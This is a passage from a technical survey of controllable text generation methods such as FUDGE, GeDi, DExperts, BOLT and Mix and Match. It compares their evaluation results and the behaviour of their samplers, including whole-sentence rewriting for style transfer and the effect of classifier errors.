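| terrible | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| wonderful | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.43 |

"Served" remains the most likely word because the sentence can still become positive later. If the predictor were perfect, this procedure would sample exactly from the language model's distribution over positive texts, without needing a Markov chain or a decision about how long to run it.

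An ordinary sentiment classifier can't replace the predictor, because it rates a prefix as if it were a complete review instead of estimating how the finished review will turn out. It gives "I expected to hate this film" a low probability of being positive. Yet a reviewer who starts this way often continues with "but", so the probability that the finished review is positive may be high. FUDGE with an ordinary classifier would therefore avoid a good opening. Most prefixes are also unlike anything in the classifier's training data, which makes its output unreliable even as a rating of the words so far.

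Yang and Klein solve this by cutting every training text at every position and giving each piece the label of the whole text. Jin, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2025) used the same method in *Toward Beginner-Friendly LLMs for Language Learning*, and they confirm that they could not use off-the-shelf classifiers because the two tasks differ. To save time, they ran the predictor only on the language model's 50 most likely tokens.

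### Contrasting two language models

GeDi gets its estimate for a prefix from a language model instead of a classifier. Its auxiliary model is class-conditional, which means that it writes differently depending on a code for "positive" or "negative" at the start. Such a model gives every prefix a probability under each code, and Bayes' rule turns the two into a classification. Leaving out a correction for length and assuming that both classes are equally common, GeDi uses

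$$P(a\mid x_{\le t})=\frac{P_a(x_{\le t})}{P_a(x_{\le t})+P_{\bar a}(x_{\le t})},\qquad P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\;P(a\mid x_{\le t})^{\omega}$$

where $P_a$ and $P_{\bar a}$ are the auxiliary model's probabilities with the desired code and the opposite one. Each code takes one run of the auxiliary model to score every token in the vocabulary, whereas FUDGE has to evaluate each candidate. According to *GeDi* (2020), classifiers built from language models in this way are usually less accurate than ordinary ones when training data is plentiful. GeDi's training therefore combines the usual language-modelling loss with a second loss for classifying texts correctly.

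The usual value of $\omega$ is 30, which would give "wonderful" nearly all the probability in the example above. Mix and Match's classifier weights of 40 to 140 have a similar effect, but GeDi applies its weight to an estimate at every token, while Mix and Match applies its weights to the whole text.

DExperts trains two separate language models, an "expert" on texts with the attribute and an "anti-expert" on texts with the opposite one. It adds the difference between their logits to those of the main model:

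$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t},a)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(z_t+\alpha(z_t^{+}-z_t^{-})\big)\;\propto\;P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\left(\frac{P^{+}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{P^{-}(x_t\mid x_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This looks unlike FUDGE, but the two are close relatives. If the expert and anti-expert matched the main model's positive and negative texts exactly, Bayes' rule would make their ratio proportional to

$$\frac{P(a\mid x_{\le t})}{1-P(a\mid x_{\le t})}$$

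DExperts would then be FUDGE with the odds of success in place of the probability, which separates the candidates more sharply. In the example, "wonderful" would rise from 43% to 93% at $\alpha=1$. Liu, Sap and colleagues used $\alpha=3.2$.

Contrasting two models also cancels what they have in common. The sentiment experts were trained on movie reviews, so both give extra probability to words about movies, and the ratio removes most of that bias. When the positive expert generated text alone, it tended to turn every text toward movies.

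### Fine-tuning, prefixes and per-text optimisation

Fine-tuning changes the language model's parameters $\theta$ to make texts with the attribute more probable, by minimising $-\sum_X\log p_\theta(X)$ over a collection of such texts. Prefix-tuning minimises the same kind of loss but keeps $\theta$ fixed and trains only a short series of vectors $\phi$. The model processes these vectors before the prompt as if they were tokens, so each prediction becomes $p_\theta(x_t\mid\phi,x_{<t})$. After either kind of training, generating a text takes about as much computation as it does without control.

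BOLT, the method of Liu, Khalifa and Wang, is closer to Mix and Match. It adds a bias $b_t$ to the logits at each position and adjusts the biases by gradient descent on an energy that combines fluency with a classifier's score for the whole text:

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\operatorname{softmax}(z_t+b_t),\qquad b\leftarrow b-\eta\,\nabla_b E$$

BOLT's biases apply to only one text, so it starts again for the next one. Gradients must also pass from the classifier to the language model's tokens, so both models must use the same vocabulary. The published sentiment classifier is a version of RoBERTa with its vocabulary replaced.

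| Method | What someone must train | Ordinary whole-text classifier is enough |
|---|---|---|
| PPLM | Classifier on one model's hidden states | No |
| FUDGE | Predictor on unfinished texts | No |
| GeDi | Class-conditional language model | No |
| DExperts | Two language models per attribute | No |
| Fine-tuning, prefix-tuning | Language model or prefix, per attribute | Not needed |
| BOLT | Nothing beyond a classifier with a matching vocabulary | Only if adapted |
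| Mix and Match | Nothing beyond the scorers | Yes |

### The link to reward training

A further kind of trained controller does accept ordinary scorers. Reward training has a language model write complete texts, scores each with a reward $r(X)$, and changes the parameters so that high-scoring texts become more probable. The usual objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model $p$. For a trained model $q$, it is

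$$J(q)=\sum_X q(X)\,r(X)-\beta\sum_X q(X)\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)}$$

The second sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far $q$ has moved from $p$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Writing $r(X)$ as $\beta\log e^{r(X)/\beta}$ puts everything under one logarithm:

$$J(q)=-\beta\sum_X q(X)\log\frac{q(X)}{p(X)\,e^{r(X)/\beta}}$$

The denominator becomes a distribution $\pi$ when divided by its total $Z$, which gives

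$$J(q)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi),\qquad \pi(X)=\frac{p(X)\,e^{r(X)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $q$. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best possible model is $q=\pi$.

The earlier three-text example of a product of experts confirms this. With $r(X)=\log p(a\mid X)$ and $\beta=1$, the objective is −1.49 for the unchanged fluency model and −0.74 for a model that always writes the fluent praise. It reaches its maximum, −0.68, for the product distribution, which assigns the fluent praise a probability of 93%.

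As shown earlier, Mix and Match's target has the same form. Reward training shares Mix and Match's main convenience, since the reward can be any number computed from a finished text and doesn't have to be differentiable.

The token-by-token methods approximate the same target. To draw from $\pi$ from left to right, a model would multiply the original probability of each token by the average of $e^{r(X)/\beta}$ over all continuations. If the reward is $\log p(a\mid X)$ and $\beta$ is 1, that average is the probability that FUDGE's predictor estimates. For other values of $\beta$, it is the average of $p(a\mid X)^{1/\beta}$, but GeDi averages the probabilities first and then raises the result to a power. The two results are not equal, so even a perfect predictor would give GeDi a somewhat different distribution from $\pi$.

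Training a controller takes computation once, while Mix and Match needs computation for every text it samples. Both may miss the target, because training may stop short of the optimum and a Markov chain may stop before it has mixed. If the user changes a weight, Mix and Match needs only new samples, while a model trained for one value of $\beta$ generally needs more training. DExperts avoids this extra training because the user can change its $\alpha$ at generation time.

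### How little training can be enough

Liu, Sap and colleagues trained their sentiment experts on fewer than 5,000 movie reviews each. Training a pair based on the smallest GPT-2 took 66 seconds on one GPU, and a pair based on GPT-2 large took a little over six minutes. Both times are far below the two-hour upper limit that Mireshghallah and colleagues give for fine-tuning their classifiers.

With these figures, training makes up for the time it takes after far fewer texts than in the two-hour example discussed earlier. At 20 tokens, DExperts took 0.19 seconds per text with the small experts and 0.33 with the large ones, compared with 8 seconds for Mix and Match. The time saved would equal the training time after about 9 texts for the small pair and about 50 for the large pair. These numbers are rough because the GPUs were different, and they also depend on the attribute. The large pair for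 toxicity took 16 hours to train on more than 1.5 million comments, and would need about 7,600 texts to save that much time.

The sentiment experts, which take little compute, worked well. The prompts in the next table are neutral, meaning GPT-2 large continued each one positively in 12 or 13 of 25 attempts. The middle columns give the share of texts that a classifier judged to have the requested sentiment.

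| System | Positive requested | Negative requested | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, no control | 50.0% | 50.0% | 29 |
| PPLM | 52.7% | 61.0% | 142–182 |
| Fine-tuned on web text with the sentiment | 77.2% | 66.7% | 31–33 |
| Expert or anti-expert writing alone | 79.8% | 75.7% | 64–65 |
| GeDi | 86.0% | 91.3% | 58–84 |
| DExperts, large experts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 46 |

The small experts did just as well, at 94.6% and 96.2%. The classifier that judged the texts was trained on the same collection of movie reviews as the experts, which may have favoured DExperts. PPLM was probably at a disadvantage because it was too slow to tune separately for sentiment. But human raters also preferred DExperts. When the task was to continue a positive prompt negatively, they chose its text over that of four of the five alternatives 62% to 78% of the time, and only GeDi came close.

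Steering against the prompt was much harder. On prompts that GPT-2 always continued negatively, DExperts produced positive text only 36% of the time.

### Twelve systems under the same conditions

Different papers use different prompts and different classifiers, so their scores are hard to compare. Lorandi and Belz ran twelve published systems on the same four sets of prompts, with three random seeds. Three classifiers judged the sentiment of each text, and the score is the average of their verdicts. Lorandi and Belz tested nine of the systems on sentiment by itself:

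| System | Method | Correct sentiment | Perplexity | Maximum tokens | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Prefix-tuning | 92.6% | 75 | 50 | 0.35 |
| DisCup | Prefix-tuning | 91.5% | 118 | 20 | 0.50 |
| GeDi | Class-conditional model | 91.2% | 99 | 100 | 2.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | Instruction without examples | 90.7% | 47 | 100 | 1.91 |
| Falcon 40B | Instruction without examples | 79.8% | 1,911 | 100 | 1.37 |
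| PPLM | Gradients on hidden states | 73.8% | 30 | unclear | 37.4 |
| BOLT | Per-text optimisation | 63.6% | 17 | 50 | 22.8 |
| CAT-PAW | PPLM with adjustable strength | 61.1% | 129 | 50 | 14.7 |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | 50.4% | 65 | 20 | 0.19 |

The first four systems are within two points of one another, and their order depends on the classifier. Two of the three classifiers gave GeDi higher scores (95.0% and 97.6%) than Prior CTG (92.8% on both). The third, which came from the Prior CTG paper, gave GeDi 81.0% and Prior CTG 92.3%. Labeling each text by majority vote instead would have put GeDi first, with 97.4%.

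The slowest systems also controlled sentiment poorly. PPLM, BOLT and CAT-PAW all repeat an optimisation for each text or token, as Mix and Match repeats its proposals. These three systems took between 15 and 37 seconds per text and scored between 61% and 74%. BOLT and PPLM produced the text with the lowest perplexity, which suggests that they steered the text only gently.

The times are not directly comparable because the length limits differ and the two prompted models ran on a faster GPU. PPLM's sentiment runs also took three times as long as its topic runs despite using 3 gradient steps per token instead of 10, possibly because the sentiment texts were longer. Liu, Sap and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using 20-token texts and a single type of GPU. GeDi took 0.28 seconds, DExperts with large experts took 0.33 and PPLM took 25.4. Mix and Match took half as long as PPLM in 2022,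 so it would be roughly 40 times slower than GeDi or DExperts.

The gap was even larger when the text had to include certain keywords. C BART, a model trained to insert given words, included all the keywords every time and took 0.05 seconds per text. BOLT included all of them in 27% of its texts and took 289 seconds per text.

### Scores that no control would give

DExperts' 50.4% is suspicious because a system that ignores the requested sentiment would average 50% on this test. Lorandi and Belz requested one positive and one negative text for every prompt. If such a system writes positive text with probability $p$ for a given prompt, it succeeds with probability $p$ on the first request and $1-p$ on the second.

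The setup probably explains the score. The settings listed for DExperts include $\alpha=0$, which removes the expert and anti-expert from the formula and leaves ordinary GPT-2 large. The published instructions for the *DExperts* code use 3.2 for positive sentiment and a negative value for negative sentiment. An unfamiliar task can't account for the drop, because about 69% of the prompts in the re-test were neutral ones like those in the original paper, where DExperts averaged 95.4%. The score is best read as a measurement of GPT-2 rather than DExperts. The timing may still be about right, since the code would presumably have run all three models before multiplying the difference between the expert and anti-expert by zero.

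Multi CTG shows the same pattern. It is supposed to control sentiment and topic together, but it got only 50.1% of sentiments and 24.9% of topics right. With two sentiments and four topics, a system that ignored the request would get 50% and 25%. Perhaps the request never reached the model, or the evaluation matched texts with the wrong targets.

These problems affect the study's broader conclusion that published scores can't be trusted. For eight results that could be compared with the original papers, the published and new scores had a correlation of only 0.31. Removing the DExperts pair, which appears to contain a mistake, raises the correlation to about 0.74. Seven pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the published scores look much less arbitrary without that pair.

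Some large differences remain. BOLT fell from 80.1% to 64.9% on sentiment, while CAT-PAW rose from 49.1% to 76.5% on topic. PPLM rose from 78.8% to 82.2% on its own prompts, even though the original figure used the best of several samples and the re-test took only one. The re-test put the requested value in front of PPLM's prompt, as in "positive:", so GPT-2 may have responded to that word as well as to the gradients. *Reproducing the Metric-Based Evaluation of a Set of Controllable Text Generation Techniques* (2024) also found that repeated evaluations don't always match the originals, even with the original code and models, and can expose reporting errors in the original work.

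### Two attributes at once

Combining attributes is the situation for which Mix and Match has the most natural answer, since a second attribute only needs a second scorer. Lorandi and Belz tested five systems on sentiment and topic together and counted a text as correct only if both were right:

| System | Sentiment | Topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 85.5% | 64.9% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | 59.7% | 86.6% | 51.9% |
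| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 87.6% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B, no examples | 67.9% | 40.7% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | 50.1% | 24.9% | 12.5% |

The paper's text ranks PPLM first, but in its table Prior CTG scores two points higher. PPLM may also have had an easier task, because the paper matches the four topics to each system's own topics and lists no PPLM equivalent for world news, sports or business. PPLM's results may therefore cover only science and technology, the easiest topic for every system.

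In every row, the share with both attributes is close to the product of the two separate shares. For Prior CTG, 85.5% of 64.9% is 55.5%, slightly above the measured 53.9%. So success on one attribute seems to have had little effect on the other, and the low joint scores come mainly from weak control of topic or sentiment separately. Adding a scorer would help with that only if it steered more strongly than these systems did.

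### Where Mix and Match would stand

Mix and Match was not among the twelve systems in the re-test, so it can only be compared with them through methods that appear in both sets of tests. In 2022 it beat PPLM by seven or eight points on an external classifier. In the re-test, PPLM was 19 points behind Prior CTG. If Mix and Match kept its lead over PPLM, it would be about 11 points behind the best trained controllers.

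The comparison through BOLT is no more encouraging. In Liu, Khalifa and Wang's tests, human raters preferred BOLT on sentiment, and Mix and Match was about 8.5 times slower. If that ratio held at the speed measured when BOLT was re-tested, Mix and Match would take more than three minutes per text, not far from the 165 seconds that Ding and colleagues measured for two attributes.

Both estimates are crude because they combine results from different prompts, lengths and classifiers, and a direct test could change the ranking. For sentiment, though, there is no sign that avoiding training gives better control, and trained controllers are much faster.

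### Prompting newer models

Lorandi and Belz chose their systems from a literature search in September 2023, and the two models they prompted, Llama 2 and Falcon, date from that year. On sentiment, Llama 2 came close to the best trained controllers, while Falcon was about 13 points behind. Both were far behind on topic. Prompting a current model should work better.

Jin and colleagues tested FUDGE, a trained controller, on a newer model, Qwen2.5-72B, and found that prompting still had limits. They wanted to control difficulty so that the model would chat in Japanese a beginner could understand. They compared FUDGE with a basic prompt, a detailed prompt containing an example dialogue and 100 known expressions, and a method that generated five replies and picked the one with the fewest difficult words. Six students talked with each version for six turns.

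| Method | Replies understood | Naturalness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 39.4% | 5.7 |
| Detailed prompt | 58.3% | 6.5 |
| Best of five replies | 58.3% | 7.5 |
| FUDGE | 83.3% | 7.3 |

The best-of-five method is the most like Mix and Match, because it applies a ready-made rule to complete texts and trains nothing. It did no better than the detailed prompt. It can only choose among the replies the model writes, so if all five are too hard, the student gets a hard one. FUDGE instead lowers the probability of difficult words while the model is writing the reply. FUDGE also kept the difficulty of the language steady during the conversation, while it rose with the two prompts.

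The advantage of 25 points comes from only 36 replies per method. In a larger test with simulated students, the share of words above the target level was 13.3% for FUDGE, 14.4% for the detailed prompt and 14.7% for best-of-five. GPT-4 with best-of-five reached 13.1%, slightly lower than FUDGE on Qwen. FUDGE could not run on GPT-4 because it needs the probabilities of many candidate tokens, not just the finished reply. A stronger model that provides only finished text can therefore compete with a weaker model under tighter control.

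Difficulty also suits FUDGE because it depends largely on individual words, so a predictor can estimate it fairly well from an unfinished reply. The results may not hold for attributes that depend on how a text ends.

*C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combines trained controllers with whole-text scorers. It fine-tunes a separate Llama 2 model for each attribute and writes a first draft from a weighted geometric mean of the models' token probabilities. BERT classifiers then score the complete draft for up to 17 attributes. Its energy function measures how far each score is from a requested level, such as 0.9 for joy, and adds a penalty when a rewrite changes attributes that were meant to stay the same. Unlike a Mix and Match classifier term, this energy does not reward exceeding the requested level.

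Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into instructions such as "slightly raise humor", and the language model rewrites the whole text to follow them. The process stops when the energy is low enough or the rounds run out. If the rounds run out, it returns the draft with the lowest energy. The process has no acceptance rule to make the drafts follow a target distribution, so the scorers guide a search for one good text.

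## Why does changing one token at a time fail, and does rewriting whole sentences help?

Forristal and colleagues found that Mix and Match rarely made text formal, and they attribute much of this failure to its sampler. The sampler changes one token per step, so each intermediate draft has to pass the acceptance test by itself.

Their example is turning "How are you?" into the Shakespearean "How art thou?". Two words have to change, so a chain that changes one word at a time must pass through either "How art you?" or "How are thou?". Both are ungrammatical, so the sampler will probably reject either step, even if the final sentence would have a much lower energy than the original.

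### How high the barrier is

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2020) measured one such barrier in *Language Generation via Combinatorial Constraint Satisfaction*. They wanted a sampler to turn "Paris is located in France" into a question. One route starts by deleting "is", which leaves "Paris located in France". The sampler accepts that step with probability $5.93\times10^{-12}$, or about one in 170 billion. If a single proposal instead moves "is" to the front, giving "Is Paris located in France?", the sampler always accepts it. They therefore let each proposal change several words, after a search for combinations that satisfy more of the constraints.

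A chain can also get stuck without any classifier, as Yamakoshi and colleagues had noticed. In *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran 30 chains that repeatedly redrew one random token from BERT's predictions and accepted every draw. In 10,000 steps per chain, they found 17 traps, stretches averaging 671 steps in which the text's meaning hardly changed. Mix and Match takes 270 steps to write a 20-token sentence, so a trap of average length would outlast the whole run. An acceptance test would not make it easier to leave a given sentence, because the test can only reject some of BERT's proposals.

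The longest trap was a row of 15 full stops, which lasted 4,950 steps. Another was "it has been used as the theme song for jesus christ superstar", where each word is BERT's top prediction given the others. Traps don't have to make sense as a whole. One chain settled on a sentence about England in which "ornamental guacamole was made by filling wooden sauce jars with vegetables".

Sana and colleagues also prove a bound on how quickly a chain can escape. Suppose that, for a group of texts, every token whose replacement would lead out of the group outscores the replacement by at least $\Delta$. The probability of leaving the group in one step is then at most

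$$|V|\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\tau$ is the temperature, which flattens BERT's predictions as it rises. Escape therefore becomes exponentially rarer as the margin grows or the temperature falls. The bound is very loose in practice. For the row of full stops it guarantees a mixing time of only 0.014 steps.

They also prove that mixing takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps for $n$ tokens if the tokens influence one another weakly enough. They estimate that BERT meets this condition only at temperatures above 10, which is far too high for coherent text. Their chains mixed quickly at much lower temperatures, but they suspect the chains did so by drifting away from coherent text.

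### What else a one-token edit can't do

To revise a token, the sampler masks it, so BERT proposes a replacement without seeing the original. If the original was a name, BERT is unlikely to propose the same name again, and even less likely to propose it at a new position. Moving "Romeo" from the start of a sentence to the end is therefore almost impossible.

BERT also learned from modern English and has no information about the task, so it rarely proposes a word like "art". If "art" had a probability of one in 10,000, the chance of BERT proposing it at a given position in eight sweeps would be less than 0.1%.

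Mix and Match is also limited by keeping the sentence length fixed. In one example from Forristal and colleagues, the source is "My wits faints" and the human translation into modern English is "I'm losing this duel of wits". Mix and Match returned "my stomach flips", which is three words long like the source but has a different meaning.

Metropolis-Hastings doesn't require a fixed sentence length. *CGMH* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) randomly replaces, inserts or deletes a word, and its acceptance rule treats a deletion as the reverse of an insertion. Its fluency score comes from a left-to-right language model, where each extra word lowers the sentence's probability. Adding insertions to Mix and Match would also require a different fluency score, because its sum of BERT logits usually rises with extra tokens.

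### Why small edits suit sentiment

These limits matter much less for reversing the sentiment of a review. Mix and Match changed "good selection of parts and accessories and reasonable prices" to "poor selection of parts and accessories and high prices". Changing only "good" gives "poor selection of parts and accessories and reasonable prices", which is an ordinary mixed review. Each edit keeps the text grammatical and makes it more negative, so the sampler doesn't have to pass through an unlikely sentence to reach the final one.

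Mireshghallah and colleagues attribute their method's good results on sentiment to its tendency to make minimal revisions, but call that tendency "hurtful" for formality. Changing one token at a time also fails for some sentiment. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "Nothing is impossible", a positive sentence that becomes ungrammatical or stops being positive after almost any one-word change.

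### Changing several tokens with BERT

One fix is to mask several tokens at once. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) shows that redrawing $k$ tokens together improves a standard measure of mixing speed by a factor of at least $k$. But the sampler has to draw the tokens jointly, and BERT fills each masked position independently of the others. Suppose that "art" and "thou" each have a 1% probability and always occur together. A joint draw would produce the pair 1% of the time. Two independent draws would produce it only 0.01% of the time, and when one of the words appeared, the other would usually be missing.

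Goyal and colleagues tried this with BERT-style models, masking many tokens at first and fewer as the chain progressed. In translation, the share of steps that changed the text rose from about 12% to 41%. In free generation, it rose only from about 9% to 20%, because the sampler rejected more proposals. The text still improved, with GPT-2 perplexity falling from about 125 to 43. Masking several tokens at once helps the chain mix, but the model still fills each gap independently of the others, and the text length is still fixed.

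### Rewriting the sentence with a prompted model

Forristal and colleagues replaced BERT as the source of proposals with Flan-T5-XXL, an instruction-following model from Google with about 11 billion parameters, roughly 100 times as many as BERT. Their method, called a block sampler because it changes a block of tokens together, works as follows:

1. Start from the source sentence.
2. Give Flan-T5 a prompt with one worked example, the current sentence and an instruction such as "Rewrite this sentence in the style of William Shakespeare."
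3. Sample a complete rewrite of any length.
4. Compute the energy of the rewrite from a style classifier and BERTScore.
5. Accept or reject the rewrite with a modified form of the standard rule.
6. Put the resulting sentence into the prompt and repeat, for 20 steps on Shakespeare or 10 on formality.
7. Run ten such chains in parallel and return the result with the lowest energy.

Flan-T5 reads the whole sentence before rewriting it, so it can keep or move a name and change "are" and "you" together. The format of the prompt noticeably affected the results, but the choice of example did not, and adding more examples did not significantly improve them.

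Forristal and colleagues left a fluency term out of the energy because Flan-T5 already writes fluently. But a correct acceptance rule would cancel out Flan-T5's preferences in the long run, leaving only the similarity score to discourage gibberish like that in the Yelp ablation. The block sampler's output is therefore probably fluent only because the sampler doesn't reach the target distribution.

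### A test against exact samples

Researchers usually can't check a sampler against its target because they can't draw exact samples from the distribution an energy defines. Forristal and colleagues avoided this problem by using a left-to-right model, LLaMA-7B, as the target. They prompted it to paraphrase one 13-token sentence from the Shakespeare data and defined the energy as the negative log-probability of each paraphrase. LLaMA could then generate 1,000 exact samples in the ordinary way.

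They compared the exact samples with 100 samples from each sampler. The block sampler took 10 steps per sample, and the one-token sampler took 130, or 10 for each token. Each step needs one pass through the target model, so the block sampler used one-thirteenth as many passes. The mean energy of its samples was still closer to that of the exact samples.

This is good evidence that larger proposals reach the right region faster, but it doesn't count the compute needed to generate them. Ten rewrites of about 13 tokens each take some 130 decoding steps of Flan-T5. The other sampler runs BERT about as many times to make its proposals, and Flan-T5 is far larger than BERT. Larger proposals save the most when the target takes a lot of compute to evaluate and the proposal model takes little to run.

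The setup also favoured the block sampler. Its proposals came from Flan-T5, which was rewriting sentences to match a model that also wrote paraphrases, while the one-token sampler could not change the length of its sentence no matter how many steps it ran. Similar average energy also doesn't show that the samples are similar, because a sampler that returned one typical paraphrase 100 times could match the average too.

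### Results on style transfer

The main experiments used 100 sentences for each direction between Shakespearean and modern English, and 300 for each direction between formal and informal. "Rerank" is a baseline that generates several independent rewrites with Flan-T5 and returns the one with the lowest energy. The J-score is the outputs' average similarity to a human rewrite, counting as zero any output that fails the style or fluency classifier.

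| Direction | System | Correct style | Fluent | J-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To Shakespearean | Block sampler | 90.0% | 84.0% | 0.286 |
| | Rerank | 78.0% | 79.0% | 0.245 |
| | Mix and Match | 24.0% | 91.0% | 0.051 |
| To modern | Block sampler | 97.0% | 94.0% | 0.320 |
| | Rerank | 77.0% | 86.0% | 0.329 |
| | Mix and Match | 47.0% | 75.0% | 0.151 |
| To formal | Block sampler | 91.0% | 91.7% | 0.504 |
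| | Rerank | 87.7% | 91.0% | 0.408 |
| | Mix and Match | 8.0% | 80.3% | 0.032 |
| To informal | Block sampler | 90.7% | 85.0% | 0.382 |
| | Rerank | 84.0% | 91.3% | 0.385 |
| | Mix and Match | 95.3% | 64.7% | 0.266 |

The block sampler beat Mix and Match on J-score in every direction, by a factor of almost 16 for formal text. It also had a higher J-score than every trained system in the comparison, although its lead over the best of them for modern text was not statistically significant. Mix and Match was more accurate only when making text informal, where small edits are often enough.

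The style accuracies come from the internal classifier, the same one used in the energy, so they are inflated for both the block sampler and the rerank baseline. Mix and Match may not have benefited in this way, because it ran with its original settings and perhaps its original classifier. The 2022 paper had no Shakespeare task, so those settings could not have included any for it. Mix and Match also ran one chain per sentence, as in its original form, without a choice among ten.

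The fluency scores are harder to interpret because, according to a footnote in the paper, the fluency classifier is the same formality classifier that behaved oddly in the 2022 tests. The footnote may be a mistake, since 85% of the block sampler's informal rewrites passed as fluent, but it leaves some doubt about what the J-score measures.

### What the modified acceptance rule gives up

Flan-T5 often returned the sentence unchanged, which made the chains slow. To compensate, Forristal and colleagues altered the acceptance rule. The standard rule uses the probability of rewriting the new sentence $\bar X$ back into the old one $X$. They used the probability of copying the old sentence instead:

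$$\min\left(1,\;e^{E(X)-E(\bar X)}\,\frac{p_{\text{prop}}(X\mid X)}{p_{\text{prop}}(\bar X\mid X)}\right)$$

Suppose Flan-T5 copies the current sentence half the time and produces one particular rewrite one time in a million, which is plausible because a sentence can have a vast number of rewrites. The altered ratio multiplies the chance of acceptance by 500,000. At a classifier weight of 20, a rewrite that lowers the classifier's confidence from 0.90 to 0.50 raises the energy by about 11.8 nats, but the sampler would still always accept it. If the reverse rewrite were just as rare, the standard rule would accept it only about eight times in a million.

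The altered rule therefore no longer guarantees the right proportions. For example, two sentences, A and B, might have equal energy. Flan-T5 proposes B from A 10% of the time and A from B 50% of the time, and otherwise copies the current sentence. The standard rule would give each sentence 50% of the samples. The altered rule accepts every proposal because their energies are equal, so the chain spends 83% of its time at A.

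Forristal and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee would need a proof of detailed balance, and they justify the change by its results. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) made a similar compromise when they used a language model to rewrite mathematics problems into harder ones. They dropped the entire correction for proposal probabilities and said that running the chain longer would not make it exact. The selected problems still trained a better model than unselected ones, so an approximate rule can be useful. Dropping the correction also meant that the proposal model only had to return text, not probabilities, so they could use Claude Haiku 4.5 through its public interface.

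Choosing the best of ten chains is a second departure from sampling. Even if each chain had produced an exact sample from the target distribution, the lowest-energy sample would follow a much narrower distribution. This helps a user who wants one good rewrite, but it means the style results measure how well a randomized search works, and are only weak evidence of whether the sampler reaches its target distribution.

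### How much comes from the better proposals

The rerank baseline is the closest test of this, since it uses the same proposal model and energy but no chain. Switching from Mix and Match to reranking achieves about 80% of the block sampler's gain in J-score for formal text and 83% for Shakespearean text. In the other two directions, reranking scored slightly higher than the block sampler, by 0.009 and 0.003, but these differences are too small to show which method is better.

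Both methods generated the same number of rewrites per sentence only on the formality task, where each generated 100. There the block sampler clearly did better in one direction, with a J-score of 0.504 against 0.408 for the reranking baseline. On Shakespeare, the baseline generated 10 rewrites and the block sampler 200, yet the baseline still led slightly in the modern direction. The block sampler's advantage in the Shakespearean direction might shrink if the baseline also had 200 rewrites.

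Repeated rewriting can also drift from the source. When translating into modern English, the block sampler produced outputs less similar to the human translations than the reranked ones were (0.344 against 0.431). The block sampler turned "My wits faints" into "I feel like my wits are fading off into the sunset". Forristal and colleagues suggest that reranking strays more often because it lacks guidance on meaning, but they describe it as using the same energy as the block sampler, including BERTScore.

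No experiment completely isolates the effect of the proposal model. That would require running BERT's one-token proposals with the new energy and ten chains, and scoring a single Flan-T5 rewrite without selection. Still, most of the improvement appears before the Markov chain starts. *Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022) had already found that models as small as GPT-2 could change a text's style with prompting and reranking, without further training.

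In *TinyStyler*, Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2024) describe Mix and Match as slow and more prone to disfluency. They trained an 800-million-parameter model to imitate an author's style from a few examples, then trained it again on the 40,000 best of the many rewrites it generated. On one test that combines style and meaning, a single output from the retrained model scored 0.40 and the best of five scored 0.43, compared with 0.33 for a prompted GPT-4. The second round of training gave the model most of the benefit of reranking, so users no longer had to generate and rank several rewrites of each text.

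Whole-sentence proposals also take more computation as texts get longer, so samplers such as *QUEST* (2024) redraw only the end of a text. Flan-T5 can make useful proposals only if a prompt conveys the style, so Forristal and colleagues expect slow mixing for attributes that are hard to put into words. An external classifier would be most valuable for those attributes, since a user who can describe a style can ask a current model for it.

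## What happens when the scorer is wrong, as with toxicity?

Better proposals help a sampler find low-energy texts sooner, including those that have low energy only because a classifier is wrong about them. The energy contains no information about the attribute except the classifier's output, so the target distribution can't separate a positive sentence from one that the classifier wrongly scores as positive.

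Classifiers are most reliable on texts that resemble their training data, but a sampler can reach any text, including near-gibberish like that in the Yelp ablation. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, saw something similar while developing MuCoLa, a sampler that adjusts the vectors representing each token. When they let these vectors drift from those of real tokens, most of the low-energy solutions were garbled text. A fluency score discourages gibberish, but it doesn't help with fluent sentences that the classifier misclassifies.

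### When the attribute is rare

Suppose that 1% of a language model's texts have the desired attribute. A classifier passes 95% of these and wrongly passes 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, the results are:

| | Classifier passes | Classifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Has the attribute | 95 | 5 |
| Lacks the attribute | 198 | 9,702 |

The classifier labels about 98% of all texts correctly, but only 95 of the 293 texts it passes, or 32%, have the attribute. If all the passing texts get the same score, even a sampler that mixes perfectly can't raise that percentage.

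A larger weight doesn't correct the classifier's errors either. If the classifier gives 0.95 to every text it passes and 0.05 to every other text, the share of samples with the attribute rises from 12% at a weight of 1 to 32% at a weight of 10. It stays at 32% for higher weights because no weight can separate texts with equal scores.

Real scores vary, so a larger weight helps if texts with the attribute tend to score higher than texts the scorer passes by mistake, but it does harm if a few of those mistakes score highest. Suppose that 2 of the 198 wrongly passed texts score 0.999 and the other passing texts still score 0.95. At a weight of 100, each of the two becomes about 150 times as probable as a text that scores 0.95, and the share of samples with the attribute falls to 16%.

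Toxicity reverses the example because the goal is non-toxic text, which is already common. If 100 of 10,000 texts are toxic, the same classifier flags 293 texts and passes 9,707, of which only 5 are toxic. Of the 293 flagged texts, 198 are harmless, and these now make up most of the classifier's errors.

### How researchers measure toxicity

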